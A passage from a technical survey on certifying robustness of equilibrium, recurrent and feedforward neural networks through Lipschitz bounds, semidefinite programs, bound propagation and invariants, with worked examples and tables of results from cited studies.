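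The infinity-norm condition also gives a damped update, $w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)w + \alpha\,\sigma(Dw + Bu + b)$, and a safe step size. For $d = -5$, the largest step it guarantees is $1/6$, which happens to take the state from 0 to the solution in one update. The condition's Lipschitz bound is looser than the matrix inequality's because it assumes the worst slopes for the feedback and the input separately. For this neuron, it gives 1, while the matrix inequality gives $1/6$. But the infinity-norm bound applies directly to the largest change in any pixel, without the conversion factor of $\sqrt n$ that a Euclidean bound needs.

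On MNIST, Jafarpour and colleagues trained networks with 100 ReLUs under each condition. Average best accuracy was 97.7% with the infinity-norm condition, 97.6% with the monotone one and 97.2% with a row-sum limit on absolute weights. Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training reduced it by two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their certificates covered larger changes per pixel than those of a monotone network, but they had converted the monotone network's bound from Euclidean distance, which loosens it by a factor of about 55 at that image size. Their networks also held up better against a gradient-based attack, which is stronger evidence because it involves no conversion. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) later added interval bounds on the output, an approach close to bound propagation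 for feedforward networks.

The choice of solver matters as much as the condition. When Winston and Kolter trained ordinary equilibrium networks with a general-purpose root finder, training diverged within a few epochs, even when the weights satisfied the monotone condition. Training was stable with Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any step size but requires a matrix inverse, and their largest network reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On that network, the simpler damped update converged only for step sizes up to 0.125.

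### Certificates from polynomial optimisation

All these bounds use only slope limits, so they ignore the offsets and the particular image. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, use the exact shape of ReLU instead. The conditions $w \ge 0$, $w \ge v$ and $w(w - v) = 0$ from the section on quadratic constraints all hold only if $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. Substituting $v = Dw + Bu + b$ turns the whole network into a list of polynomial conditions on $u$ and $w$. To certify an image, they take each wrong class and maximise its score minus the predicted class's score over all inputs within the allowed distance. If every maximum is negative, the label can't change. This problem is nonconvex, so they relax it to a semidefinite program, which gives an upper bound on each maximum.

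This method suits equilibrium networks because they have a single hidden layer, however complicated the loop, so the program has one block of hidden variables. One variant of the method bounds the Lipschitz constant in a chosen norm, and another encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid. On MNIST, both variants and the direct test of the label certified more than an earlier Euclidean Lipschitz bound did, and the direct test worked best. The direct test needs a separate program for each image and each wrong class, while one Lipschitz bound can be used for many images.

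Chen and colleagues also found monotone networks much less robust to changes limited per pixel than to changes limited in Euclidean length. Some difference is unavoidable at equal radius, because the per-pixel set of perturbations contains the Euclidean set. A more informative comparison is with feedforward networks, some of which earlier work had certified on MNIST for changes of 0.1 per pixel.

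### The MNIST experiment of 2020

Revay and colleagues trained equilibrium networks with 80 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits, each with a Lipschitz bound fixed in advance. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. For comparison, they trained a monotone network, an unconstrained equilibrium network and feedforward networks with Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin method. The table includes the one of these that did best against perturbations of length 5.

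| Network | Certified bound | Largest ratio found | Error, no attack | Error, size 5 | Error, size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.4% | 14.4% | 42.6% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.4% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 1 | 0.865 | 2.4% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 5 | 2.91 | 1.8% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| Monotone | – | 7.75 | 2.0% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
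| Unconstrained | – | 239 | 2.1% | 48.8% | 77.9% |
| Feedforward, margin training | – | 17.5 | 2.3% | 59.4% | 88.1% |

Manchester and colleagues summarise the result at size 5 as an error of around 15%, against 50 to 60% for the other networks. The 15% figure applies to the tightest bounds, and most of the advantage is gone with a bound of 5. The certificates were accurate. For bounds of 1 or less, the largest ratio of output change to input change found by an attack was 86 to 93% of the certified limit.

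The error rates under attack are weaker evidence because they come from a fast gradient-based attack, and a better one could raise them. The unconstrained network also made fewer errors than the monotone one at both sizes, although its largest observed ratio was about 30 times higher. Its steepest regions may lie far from the test images, or the attack may have missed the worst perturbations. On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional network with a bound of 2 had an error of 56% under an attack of size 10, compared with 72% for a monotone network. Without an attack, its error was 22.8%, compared with 19.5% for the monotone network.

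Later research has turned to larger models and the computing resources needed to run them. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) studies networks that process an image at several resolutions, and *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies the effect of rounding weights to fewer digits. The monotone condition gives a simple safety margin for this rounding. If the smallest eigenvalue of $I - \tfrac12(D + D^\top)$ is $m$ and rounding adds an error matrix $E$ to $D$, that eigenvalue falls by at most $\|E\|$. The equation therefore still has exactly one solution for every input if $\|E\| < m$.

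## Unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same function as a deep feedforward network. Once it is rewritten in that form, a step called unrolling, any feedforward certificate can be applied to it. The resulting guarantee covers only the chosen number of steps, called the horizon.

### Time steps as layers

Take the plain recurrent network

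$$h_t = \sigma(Wh_{t-1} + Uu_t + b), \qquad y_t = Ch_t + c .$$

Writing out three steps gives

$$h_1 = \sigma(Wh_0 + Uu_1 + b),\quad h_2 = \sigma(Wh_1 + Uu_2 + b),\quad h_3 = \sigma(Wh_2 + Uu_3 + b),\quad y_3 = Ch_3 + c .$$

This is a feedforward network with three hidden layers that share the same weights. Each layer also receives its own input $u_t$, unlike in an ordinary feedforward network. The initial state $h_0$ is another input to the first layer, so an error in $h_0$ is also an input disturbance.

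For the neuron $h_t = \tanh(a\,h_{t-1} + u_t)$ we can compute the Lipschitz constant of the unrolled network by hand. At zero state and zero input every tanh has slope 1, and small changes obey

$$\Delta h_N = a^N\Delta h_0 + a^{N-1}\Delta u_1 + \dots + a\,\Delta u_{N-1} + \Delta u_N .$$

For positive $a$ the function is nowhere steeper, because no slope of tanh exceeds 1. The constant from the inputs and the initial state to the last output is therefore

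$$L_N = \sqrt{1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2N}} .$$

| $a$ | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4.16 | 6.61 | 7.09 |
| 1.01 | 1.42 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 17.9 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.56 | 11.1 | 69 | 150 million | infinite |

At $a = 1.2$ the constant soon becomes too large to be useful. In the middle rows, the neurons with weights 0.99 and 1.01 have similar constants after ten steps, but with more steps the first constant levels off and the second grows without bound. Unrolling a network for any finite number of steps therefore cannot prove that its constant levels off.

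### RNN-SDP

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, apply the LipSDP argument to the unrolled network and call the method RNN-SDP. They stack all the inputs and states into one vector,

$$z = (u_1,\dots,u_N,\ h_0, h_1,\dots,h_N),$$

which has $mN + n(N+1)$ entries for $m$ inputs and $n$ neurons. Two matrices then pick out what the proof needs. The product $Az$ lists what goes into the activation functions at all steps, apart from the offsets, and $Bz$ lists what comes out. For two steps they are

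$$A = \begin{bmatrix} U & 0 & W & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & U & 0 & W & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

The claim to prove is

$$\|C\Delta h_N\|^2 - \rho\,\Big(\|\Delta h_0\|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\Delta u_t\|^2\Big) \le 0 .$$

As in LipSDP, the S-procedure adds the diagonal constraint on the activation functions, here $2\,(B\Delta z)^\top T(A\Delta z - B\Delta z) \ge 0$. For two steps the result is the LMI

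$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & 0 & 0 & U^\top T_1 & 0 \\ 0 & -\rho I & 0 & 0 & U^\top T_2 \\ 0 & 0 & -\rho I & W^\top T_1 & 0 \\ T_1U & 0 & T_1W & -2T_1 & W^\top T_2 \\ 0 & T_2U & 0 & T_2W & C^\top C - 2T_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The solver minimises $\rho$ over $\rho$ and the multipliers, and $\sqrt\rho$ is the bound. Each neuron has one multiplier per time step, $nN$ in all. The published formulas contain two misprints. They give $T$ the size for a single time step, and they write $A$ beside $B$ instead of above it. For the tanh neuron above, the program returns the exact values in the table.

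The program bounds only the last output. To cover a whole sequence, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve it once for every length from 1 to $N$ and take the largest result. Solving it only for length $N$ could miss a larger constant at a shorter length. For the neuron $h_t = \tanh(0.9h_{t-1} + 0.2u_t)$, the constant is 0.92 after one step, when an error in the initial state still has nearly its full effect, but only 0.46 after a hundred steps.

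A single program could cover all the outputs by bounding their combined size. The resulting constant is never below the constant for a single output, because a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all disturbances, including those that leave the later inputs unchanged. Hamelbeck and Schiffer reject this option because, they argue, it can understate the sensitivity of early outputs. In their example, the input changes by 4 and then 3, and the output by 5 and then 0. The combined ratio is $5/5 = 1$, although the first output changed by 5/4 of the first input change. But if only the first input changed, the combined ratio would be at least 5/4, since any change in later outputs can only raise it. The drawback of the combined constant is that it can be much larger than the constant for a single output. For the tanh neuron with $a = 0.5$, it approaches 2 on long sequences, compared with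 1.15 for the last output.

### The three-tank experiment

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on a simulated row of three water tanks, each draining into the next. They trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels from the inflows, using sequences of 100 steps. A penalty pushed down the norm of $W$, and training did not stop until the norm was below 1, so all 100 networks pass the simplest test for contraction.

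To judge the bounds, they searched for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change, since any such ratio is a lower limit on the true constant. Random testing would have made the networks look safer than they are, because gradient ascent from five starting points found much larger ratios than ten million random pairs did. The gap grew with the length of the sequence.

At length 1, the average certified bound was less than 1% above the best ratio found. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%. The true constant lies between the bound and the best ratio found. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute most of the gap to the certificate rather than the search, which is plausible but unproven. One likely cause is that the program ignores the offsets, so it has to cover the case where every neuron is at its steepest at every step. Length 1 is easier, with a single hidden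 layer and an initial state that the search can choose freely.

Both the bounds and the ratios were largest at length 1 and levelled off after about ten steps. An error in the initial state did more harm than the input disturbances, but its effect faded over time. So for the average network, the worst case over the sequence is the first output, where the bound is tight. The 30% matters for predictions far ahead.

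Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the bounds by assuming that every input lies between −1 and 1. This gives local slope limits, as in the local version of LipSDP, but it lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average. The small gain is unsurprising for tanh because whenever a neuron's range contains 0, its upper slope limit stays at 1 and only the lower limit improves. They concluded that such a gain does not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

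### Unrolling or a dissipation inequality

A dissipation inequality can bound the last output too, for all lengths at once. For the tanh neuron with $a = 0.5$, the slope restriction gives $|\Delta h_t| \le |0.5\Delta h_{t-1} + \Delta u_t|$. Since

$$0.75\,\Delta h_{t-1}^2 + \Delta u_t^2 - 0.75\,(0.5\Delta h_{t-1} + \Delta u_t)^2 = (0.75\,\Delta h_{t-1} - 0.5\,\Delta u_t)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

the stored quantity $0.75\,\Delta h_t^2$ never grows by more than $\Delta u_t^2$. Adding up the steps gives

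$$\Delta h_N^2 \le \Delta h_0^2 + \tfrac43\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Delta u_t^2 .$$

This proves a constant of $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$ for every $N$, the same figure that the unrolled program approaches from below.

The unrolled bound is never looser than a bound of this type. If one set of multipliers proves the one-step inequality, repeating those multipliers at every step satisfies the unrolled LMI. The unrolled program can also choose different multipliers at different steps, which helps mainly on short sequences. At length 1, it gives 1.12 for this neuron instead of 1.15. It also gives a bound when the one-step proof must fail. The neuron with $a = 1.2$ has no finite gain, but over ten steps its constant of 11.1 is correct and may be good enough. Hamelbeck and Schiffer state that their method requires a stable network, but stability is needed only for a bound that stays finite as the length grows.

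Unrolling makes the matrix much larger. With 100 neurons, 5 inputs and 100 steps, the unrolled matrix has 10,600 rows, and covering every output takes 100 programs of increasing size. The one-step matrix has 205 rows regardless of the horizon. Most blocks of the unrolled matrix are zero because each step connects only to its neighbours, so the sparsity method of Xue and colleagues for LipSDP should help, but the amount of computation still grows with the horizon.

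Hamelbeck and Schiffer stress initial-state errors most. They have in mind predictive control, where a controller restarts its model at every cycle from an estimated state, so the effect of a wrong start never has time to fade. The gain $\gamma$ alone does not describe this effect, but the term $V_0$ in the dissipation inequality does, so a user only has to keep $P$ along with $\gamma$. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's claim that the gain bounds of Revay and colleagues leave the effect out is therefore too strong.

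RNN-SDP is more convenient here because it produces a single number. But it weights an error of 1 in a hidden state the same as an error of 1 in an inflow, although hidden states have no physical unit. Replacing $\rho$ with a new unknown $\rho_0$ in the block for $h_0$ would separate the effects of the two errors, as the dissipation inequality does.

### Bound propagation through time

Bound propagation also works on an unrolled recurrent network. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) carries the straight-line bounds on the activation functions backwards through the time steps to bound the last output by linear functions of the whole input sequence. A binary search then finds the largest disturbance for which the predicted label provably stays the same.

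Unlike RNN-SDP, this approach can handle LSTM and GRU networks, because it can enclose products such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ between two planes. POPQORN finds the planes by gradient descent, which is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs that read an image in 4 pieces (frames) and a day for those with 14. The initial state is fixed in these calculations, but the final formula is linear in it, so allowing for an error there would add one more term.

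Two later verifiers made the enclosures tighter and reduced the computation they required. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, which uses linear programming to fit a plane to sampled points of the product, then shifts the plane until it bounds the product everywhere. Prover computes five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the label. On one set of two-layer LSTMs with 4 frames, where each pixel could change by up to 0.013, it certified 89% of the test images with mixtures and 39% with single planes. Prover was also the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers.

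*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms between −1 and 1. Neurons share these terms, which preserves correlations between them. For example, if two neurons both equal $\epsilon$, their difference is exactly 0, whereas separate intervals from −1 to 1 would allow any difference from −2 to 2. For a plain recurrent network with two frames, the certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. For a small LSTM, the running time fell from 46.78 minutes to 2.66 minutes.

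Certification still works less well on longer sequences. At a change of 0.01 per pixel, Prover certified 91% of images for an LSTM with 4 frames but 63% for one with 7. With Cert-RNN, the average radius for LSTMs with 1, 2, 4 and 7 frames was 0.0187, 0.0176, 0.0095 and 0.0056. The radius shrank even though fewer pixels were allowed to change, since each radius covers changes to only one frame and frames contain fewer pixels when there are more frames. These are different networks, and some of the decline may occur because those with more frames are actually more sensitive. But Ryou and colleagues also found that the certified radius within one network was smallest for the earliest frames, which they attribute to approximation errors that pass through every later step.

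Such errors can grow even when the network itself is contracting. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example without any activation functions:

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}h_{t-1} + \frac12\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}u_t, \qquad |u_t| \le \epsilon .$$

This is the matrix that failed the weighted row-sum test for contraction despite its norm of 0.85. The true state stays within $4.7\epsilon$ of zero. Interval arithmetic encloses the states in an axis-aligned box. The matrix rotates this box by 45 degrees, and the next axis-aligned box has to contain the rotated corners. The half-width after $t$ steps is $2.5\epsilon(1.2^t - 1)$, which exceeds $22{,}000\epsilon$ at $t = 50$. A quadratic certificate avoids this growth because the matrix maps a disc to a smaller disc.

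Recent verifiers therefore aim to reduce the errors that affect the result most. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the neurons' ranges at zero, which makes ReLU exact on each part. To limit the number of parts, they rank the time steps by their contribution to the result and split only at the most critical ones. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) instead tightens the enclosure of the LSTM products.

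### Invariants instead of copies

Unrolling is an even bigger problem for exact verifiers, because their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for an invariant, a statement about the state that holds at the start and remains true after every step.

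Their running example is the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + u_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs between −3 and 3. The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. A suitable invariant is $h_t \le 3t$. It holds at $t = 0$, and each step adds at most 3, so it holds at every later step. After five steps the output is therefore at most 15. A feedforward verifier can check both the invariant and the final claim on a single copy of the network, with the previous state as an extra input.

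On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify answered a query covering 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons each, RnnVerify proved robustness in 67% of 2,850 cases, with horizons of 2 to 20 steps. The undecided cases were more common at long horizons.

The form of the invariant explains much of this. RnnVerify uses bounds proportional to time, but the states of a stable network don't keep growing. For $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_{t-1} + u_t)$ with the same inputs, the best bound of that form is still $3t$, which reaches 540 after 180 steps. The constant bound $h_t \le 6$ is also an invariant, because $0.5\cdot 6 + 3 = 6$.

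Xie and Alanwar use constant bounds of this kind for state-space models such as Mamba, which process text with a state of fixed size. In these models, each state entry decays by its own non-negative factor and doesn't mix with the others within a layer, so the boxes do not rotate. With a fixed factor $a < 1$ and input errors of at most $r$, the error in an entry settles at no more than $r/(1-a)$. Their full method also covers stacked layers and factors that depend on the input, and the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the text. On one task, small models with a simple gated recurrence, trained with this certificate from the start, kept over 80% accuracy on undisturbed text, while Mamba fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

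A dissipation inequality uses the same induction over time. Its invariant is a quadratic bound on the difference between two runs, whereas RnnVerify uses linear bounds on the state of one run. The quadratic form lets a semidefinite program find and prove the invariant together, while RnnVerify has to repeatedly propose and check candidates.

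## Treating the layers of a feedforward network as time steps

Layer $k$ of a feedforward network can be treated as the update that a dynamical system performs at time $k$, which is the reverse of unrolling time steps into layers. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) presents a method based on this view. The benefit is mainly computational. A dissipation inequality applies to one time step at a time, so its counterpart for layers needs only small matrices, however deep the network is.

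### One inequality per layer

Run the network on two inputs and let $\Delta x^k$ be the difference between the two sets of values after $k$ hidden layers, with $\Delta x^0 = \Delta u$. Give each layer a quadratic function $V_k = \Delta x^{k\top}X_k\,\Delta x^k$ with an unknown symmetric matrix $X_k$, and require

$$V_0 = \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2,\qquad V_{k+1} \le V_k,\qquad \|W^\ell\Delta x^\ell\|^2 \le V_\ell .$$

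Chained together, these conditions give $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le V_\ell \le \dots \le V_0 = \rho\|\Delta u\|^2$, so $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound.

In dynamic programming terms, $V_k$ is a value function that bounds how much a difference at layer $k$ can affect the output. The ideal choice is the squared output difference that the remaining layers actually produce. It would give the exact Lipschitz constant but is far too complicated to compute with, so Pauli and colleagues use quadratic functions, as control engineers usually do.

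The middle condition fails for arbitrary $\Delta x^{k+1}$, so the S-procedure again adds the diagonal constraint on the activation functions. With a diagonal matrix $T_k$ of multipliers, this gives one small LMI per layer:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -X_k & W^{k\top}T_k \\ T_kW^k & X_{k+1} - 2T_k \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

In a network with 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP's single LMI has more than 5,000 rows. When the layers are treated as time steps, no LMI has more than about 200 rows, although each $X_k$ adds 5,050 unknowns. A solver still has to find all the matrices together, since $X_k$ appears in the conditions for two neighbouring layers.

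The split loses no accuracy. Adding the small LMIs, each placed in its own rows and columns, cancels every intermediate $X_k$ and leaves the large LMI. Pauli and colleagues proved the converse, that every solution of the large LMI splits in this way.

The ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ shows what the matrices $X_k$ do. With $\rho = 1$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the small LMI allows

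$$X_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V_1 = (\Delta x_1 - \Delta x_2)^2 .$$

This equals the squared output difference, so the bound is 1. The norm product corresponds to choosing a multiple of the identity for $X_1$. That choice has to allow for $2(\Delta x_1^2 + \Delta x_2^2)$, which includes changes that cancel at the output, so the bound rises to 2.

### Where the analogy with time stops

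Pauli and colleagues urge caution about treating layers as time steps, because the values of different layers usually belong to different spaces. A recurrent network has the same state variables at every step, and one matrix $P$ can measure the gap between two trajectories at all of them. A feedforward classifier may go from 784 pixels to 100 neurons to 10 scores, so each layer needs a matrix of its own size. The update rule also changes between layers, perhaps from a convolution to pooling to an ordinary weight matrix, so it makes little sense to ask whether such a network contracts.

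The input also has a different role in a feedforward network, where it is the starting state of the imagined system and nothing enters afterwards. The network's Lipschitz constant therefore corresponds to the effect of an error in the starting state after a fixed number of steps.

Because the number of layers is fixed, the proof needs no stability condition. For example, for three layers $x^{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x^k)$ with output $x^3$, the values $X_0,\dots,X_3 = 64, 16, 4, 1$ satisfy every condition and prove the exact constant, 8. The recurrent network $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t + u_t)$ has no such certificate for unlimited time, because a single positive $P$ would have to satisfy $4P \le P$.

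### Convolutions as systems on a grid

A convolution computes each output pixel from a small patch of input pixels, with the same weights at every position. A layer that maps a 14 × 14 image with 8 channels to another of the same size becomes a 1,568 × 1,568 matrix when written as an ordinary matrix. Pauli and colleagues avoid this matrix by treating the convolution as a Roesser model, which is control engineers' name for a dynamical system whose "time" runs along the rows and columns of the image.

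For a 2 × 2 patch and one channel, the convolution is

$$y_{i,j} = a\,u_{i,j} + b\,u_{i,j-1} + c\,u_{i-1,j} + d\,u_{i-1,j-1} .$$

Two states are enough. The state $q$ carries information from one column to the next, and $p$ from one row to the next:

$$q_{i,j+1} = u_{i,j},\qquad p_{i+1,j} = c\,u_{i,j} + d\,q_{i,j},\qquad y_{i,j} = p_{i,j} + b\,q_{i,j} + a\,u_{i,j} .$$

The proof is then a dissipation inequality with a stored quantity in each direction. Write $|z|_P^2$ for $z^\top Pz$ and let all letters stand for differences between two images. It is enough that, at every pixel,

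$$|p_{i+1,j}|_{P_1}^2 + |q_{i,j+1}|_{P_2}^2 + |y_{i,j}|_{X_{k+1}}^2 \;\le\; |p_{i,j}|_{P_1}^2 + |q_{i,j}|_{P_2}^2 + |u_{i,j}|_{X_k}^2 .$$

Summing over the image cancels the stored terms between neighbouring pixels, and these terms are zero at the edges where the states start. This leaves $V_{k+1} \le V_k$ for the whole layer. With 8 channels, 3 × 3 patches and activation functions included, the LMI has 48 rows for any image size.

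A one-dimensional case fits on one line. For $y_j = u_j + u_{j-1}$, the state is $q_j = u_{j-1}$, and with $P = 2$ and $\rho = 4$,

$$2q_j^2 + 4u_j^2 - 2u_j^2 - (u_j + q_j)^2 = (u_j - q_j)^2 \ge 0 .$$

The bound of 2 is exact for an infinite row of pixels. For a row of 14 the true constant is about 1.99, so ignoring the edges loosens the bound only slightly. The bound is looser for two-dimensional convolutions. The certificate uses the same $X_k$ at every pixel and keeps the stored quantities for rows and columns separate, and neither choice is necessarily optimal.

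Other layers need only a small condition linking the incoming matrix to the outgoing one. Pauli and colleagues give such conditions for pooling, residual connections and activation functions that sort their inputs. The proof for one-dimensional convolutions also covers state-space layers, which are linear systems with a memory that run along a sequence, because it does not depend on the special form of the system matrices.

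### Bounds on image classifiers

In tests on purely convolutional networks with 2 to 16 layers, LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest, where it took more than 5,000 times as long as the layer-wise method. Pauli and colleagues also merged the 16 layers of one network into 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 block. The bound stayed the same, but solving many small LMIs was faster than solving a few large ones.

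The next table gives Lipschitz bounds, with computing times in brackets, for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. "Split LipSDP" applies LipSDP to pieces of the network and multiplies the resulting bounds.

| Network | Accuracy | Layer-wise LMIs | Split LipSDP | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.0% | 201.5 (126 s) | 292.4 (17 s) | 423.7 |
| MNIST, two convolutional and two ordinary layers | 96.0% | 7.04 (909 s) | 9.63 (7,344 s) | 16.06 |
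| MNIST, 18-layer residual, no convolutions | 97.4% | 7,265 (59 s) | 127,800 (1 s) | 443,500 |
| MNIST, 18-layer residual, convolutional | 98.7% | 3.6 × 10⁸ (98 s) | 9.8 × 10⁷ (77,471 s) | 7.8 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 61.2% | 3,183 (152 s) | 3,135 (22 s) | 4,876 |

The largest improvement over the norm product, a factor of 61, is for the residual network without convolutions. On the convolutional residual network, split LipSDP gives a bound less than a third as large, but takes more than 21 hours. Pauli and colleagues attribute the looser bound to the two-dimensional model of the convolutions, and on CIFAR-10 they also suspect the treatment of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch.

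Most of these bounds are still too large to certify much. By the margin formula from the first section, a generous margin of 10 gives a radius of about 1.0 for the network with the bound of 7.04, but only 0.035 for LeNet-5 on MNIST. For the convolutional residual network, even the best bound gives a radius of less than one ten-millionth. The layer-wise method also ran out of memory on two larger networks, which Pauli and colleagues then had to split into pieces. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, this took almost two and a half hours and lowered the norm product only from 1.7 × 10⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁷.

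### Chordal sparsity

Xue and colleagues reached the same decomposition from graph theory, without treating layers as time steps. Their graph has one point for each row of the LipSDP matrix, and two points are connected if the matrix can have a nonzero entry in the corresponding position. All the points of two neighbouring layers are connected with each other, forming a clique, and no point is connected to a layer beyond the next one. The graph is chordal, which means that every cycle of four or more points has a connection between two points that are not neighbours in the cycle. By a classical theorem, a matrix with such a pattern has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices that also have no positive eigenvalue, each with nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of one clique.

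The cliques overlap in one layer, and the matrix $X_k$ describes how the summands divide the overlapping block. Pauli and colleagues note that their LMIs are therefore equivalent to the chordal ones for ordinary networks. The dynamical view also covers convolutions and other layer types, and the chordal view extends to other matrix problems with a chain structure. For example, *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization (2021)* describes a different semidefinite test of an MNIST classifier with two layers of 64 neurons, in which exploiting sparsity cut the computing time by two orders of magnitude.

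Xue and colleagues tested 50 random networks, 10 to 50 neurons wide and 5 to 50 layers deep. Their method was faster than LipSDP mainly on networks with about 20 or more layers, and its bounds were no looser. They also offered a setting that couples nearby neurons to tighten the bounds, but it relied on the coupled multipliers that later proved invalid.

### ECLipsE: one layer after another

Both decompositions still leave one semidefinite program for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, solve the layers in order instead. Scale the certificate so that $X_0 = I$. Once the multipliers $T_k$ are fixed, a Schur complement gives the largest matrix that the small LMI allows for the next layer:

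$$X_{k+1} = 2T_k - T_k\Gamma_kT_k, \qquad \Gamma_k = W^kX_k^{-1}W^{k\top} .$$

After the last hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the norm of $W^\ell X_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}$. This recursion is exact, so any loss relative to LipSDP comes from the choice of multipliers.

ECLipsE chooses $T_k$ by solving a small SDP that looks one layer ahead. The SDP maximises the number $c$ for which $X_{k+1} - c\,W^{k+1\top}W^{k+1}$ has no negative eigenvalue, which keeps the next layer's input differences as small as possible. Layers beyond the next one do not affect this choice. If the next layer has one very sensitive neuron and one insensitive neuron, and the output depends only on the insensitive one, the SDP chooses $T_k$ mainly to limit the sensitive neuron, even though that neuron does not affect the output.

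ECLipsE-Fast replaces the SDPs with the formula $T_k = I/\|\Gamma_k\|$. For the ramp, $\Gamma_0$ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones with norm 2, so both multipliers are 1/2 and the bound is $\sqrt2$. ECLipsE finds the exact value of 1 because it accounts for the next layer, which is the output layer when there is only one hidden layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random ReLU networks, using a laptop. The table shows the results for 80 neurons per layer, with each bound given as a fraction of the norm product.

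| Layers | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | over 15 min | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | over 15 min | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Whenever LipSDP finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% larger, so looking one layer ahead was nearly always enough on these networks. ECLipsE-Fast's bound was equally close to that of LipSDP-Layer, the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per layer.

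Their tables also list smaller bounds from Combettes and Pesquet's method, but these values look wrong. Each is half of LipSDP-Layer's bound. For a network with one hidden layer, the method averages the product of the weight matrices' norms and the norm of the matrices' product, so its bound must be at least half the product of the norms. For one such network, the tables list a bound of 0.469, but half the product of the norms is 0.510.

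Width is harder to handle than depth. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate the computational complexity as $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 388 seconds at width 150 and 1,387 seconds at width 200, and it did not finish within the 30-minute limit at width 300. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at width 1,000, but its bound was 91% of the norm product, compared with 87% at width 150. ECLipsE-Fast therefore improves little on the norm product for very wide random networks.

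The recursion can also start or stop at any layer. Xu and Sivaranjani use this in their later local version to certify a block of consecutive layers or a few selected outputs, for example in a network that can return an answer before its last layer.

### Better formulas without an SDP

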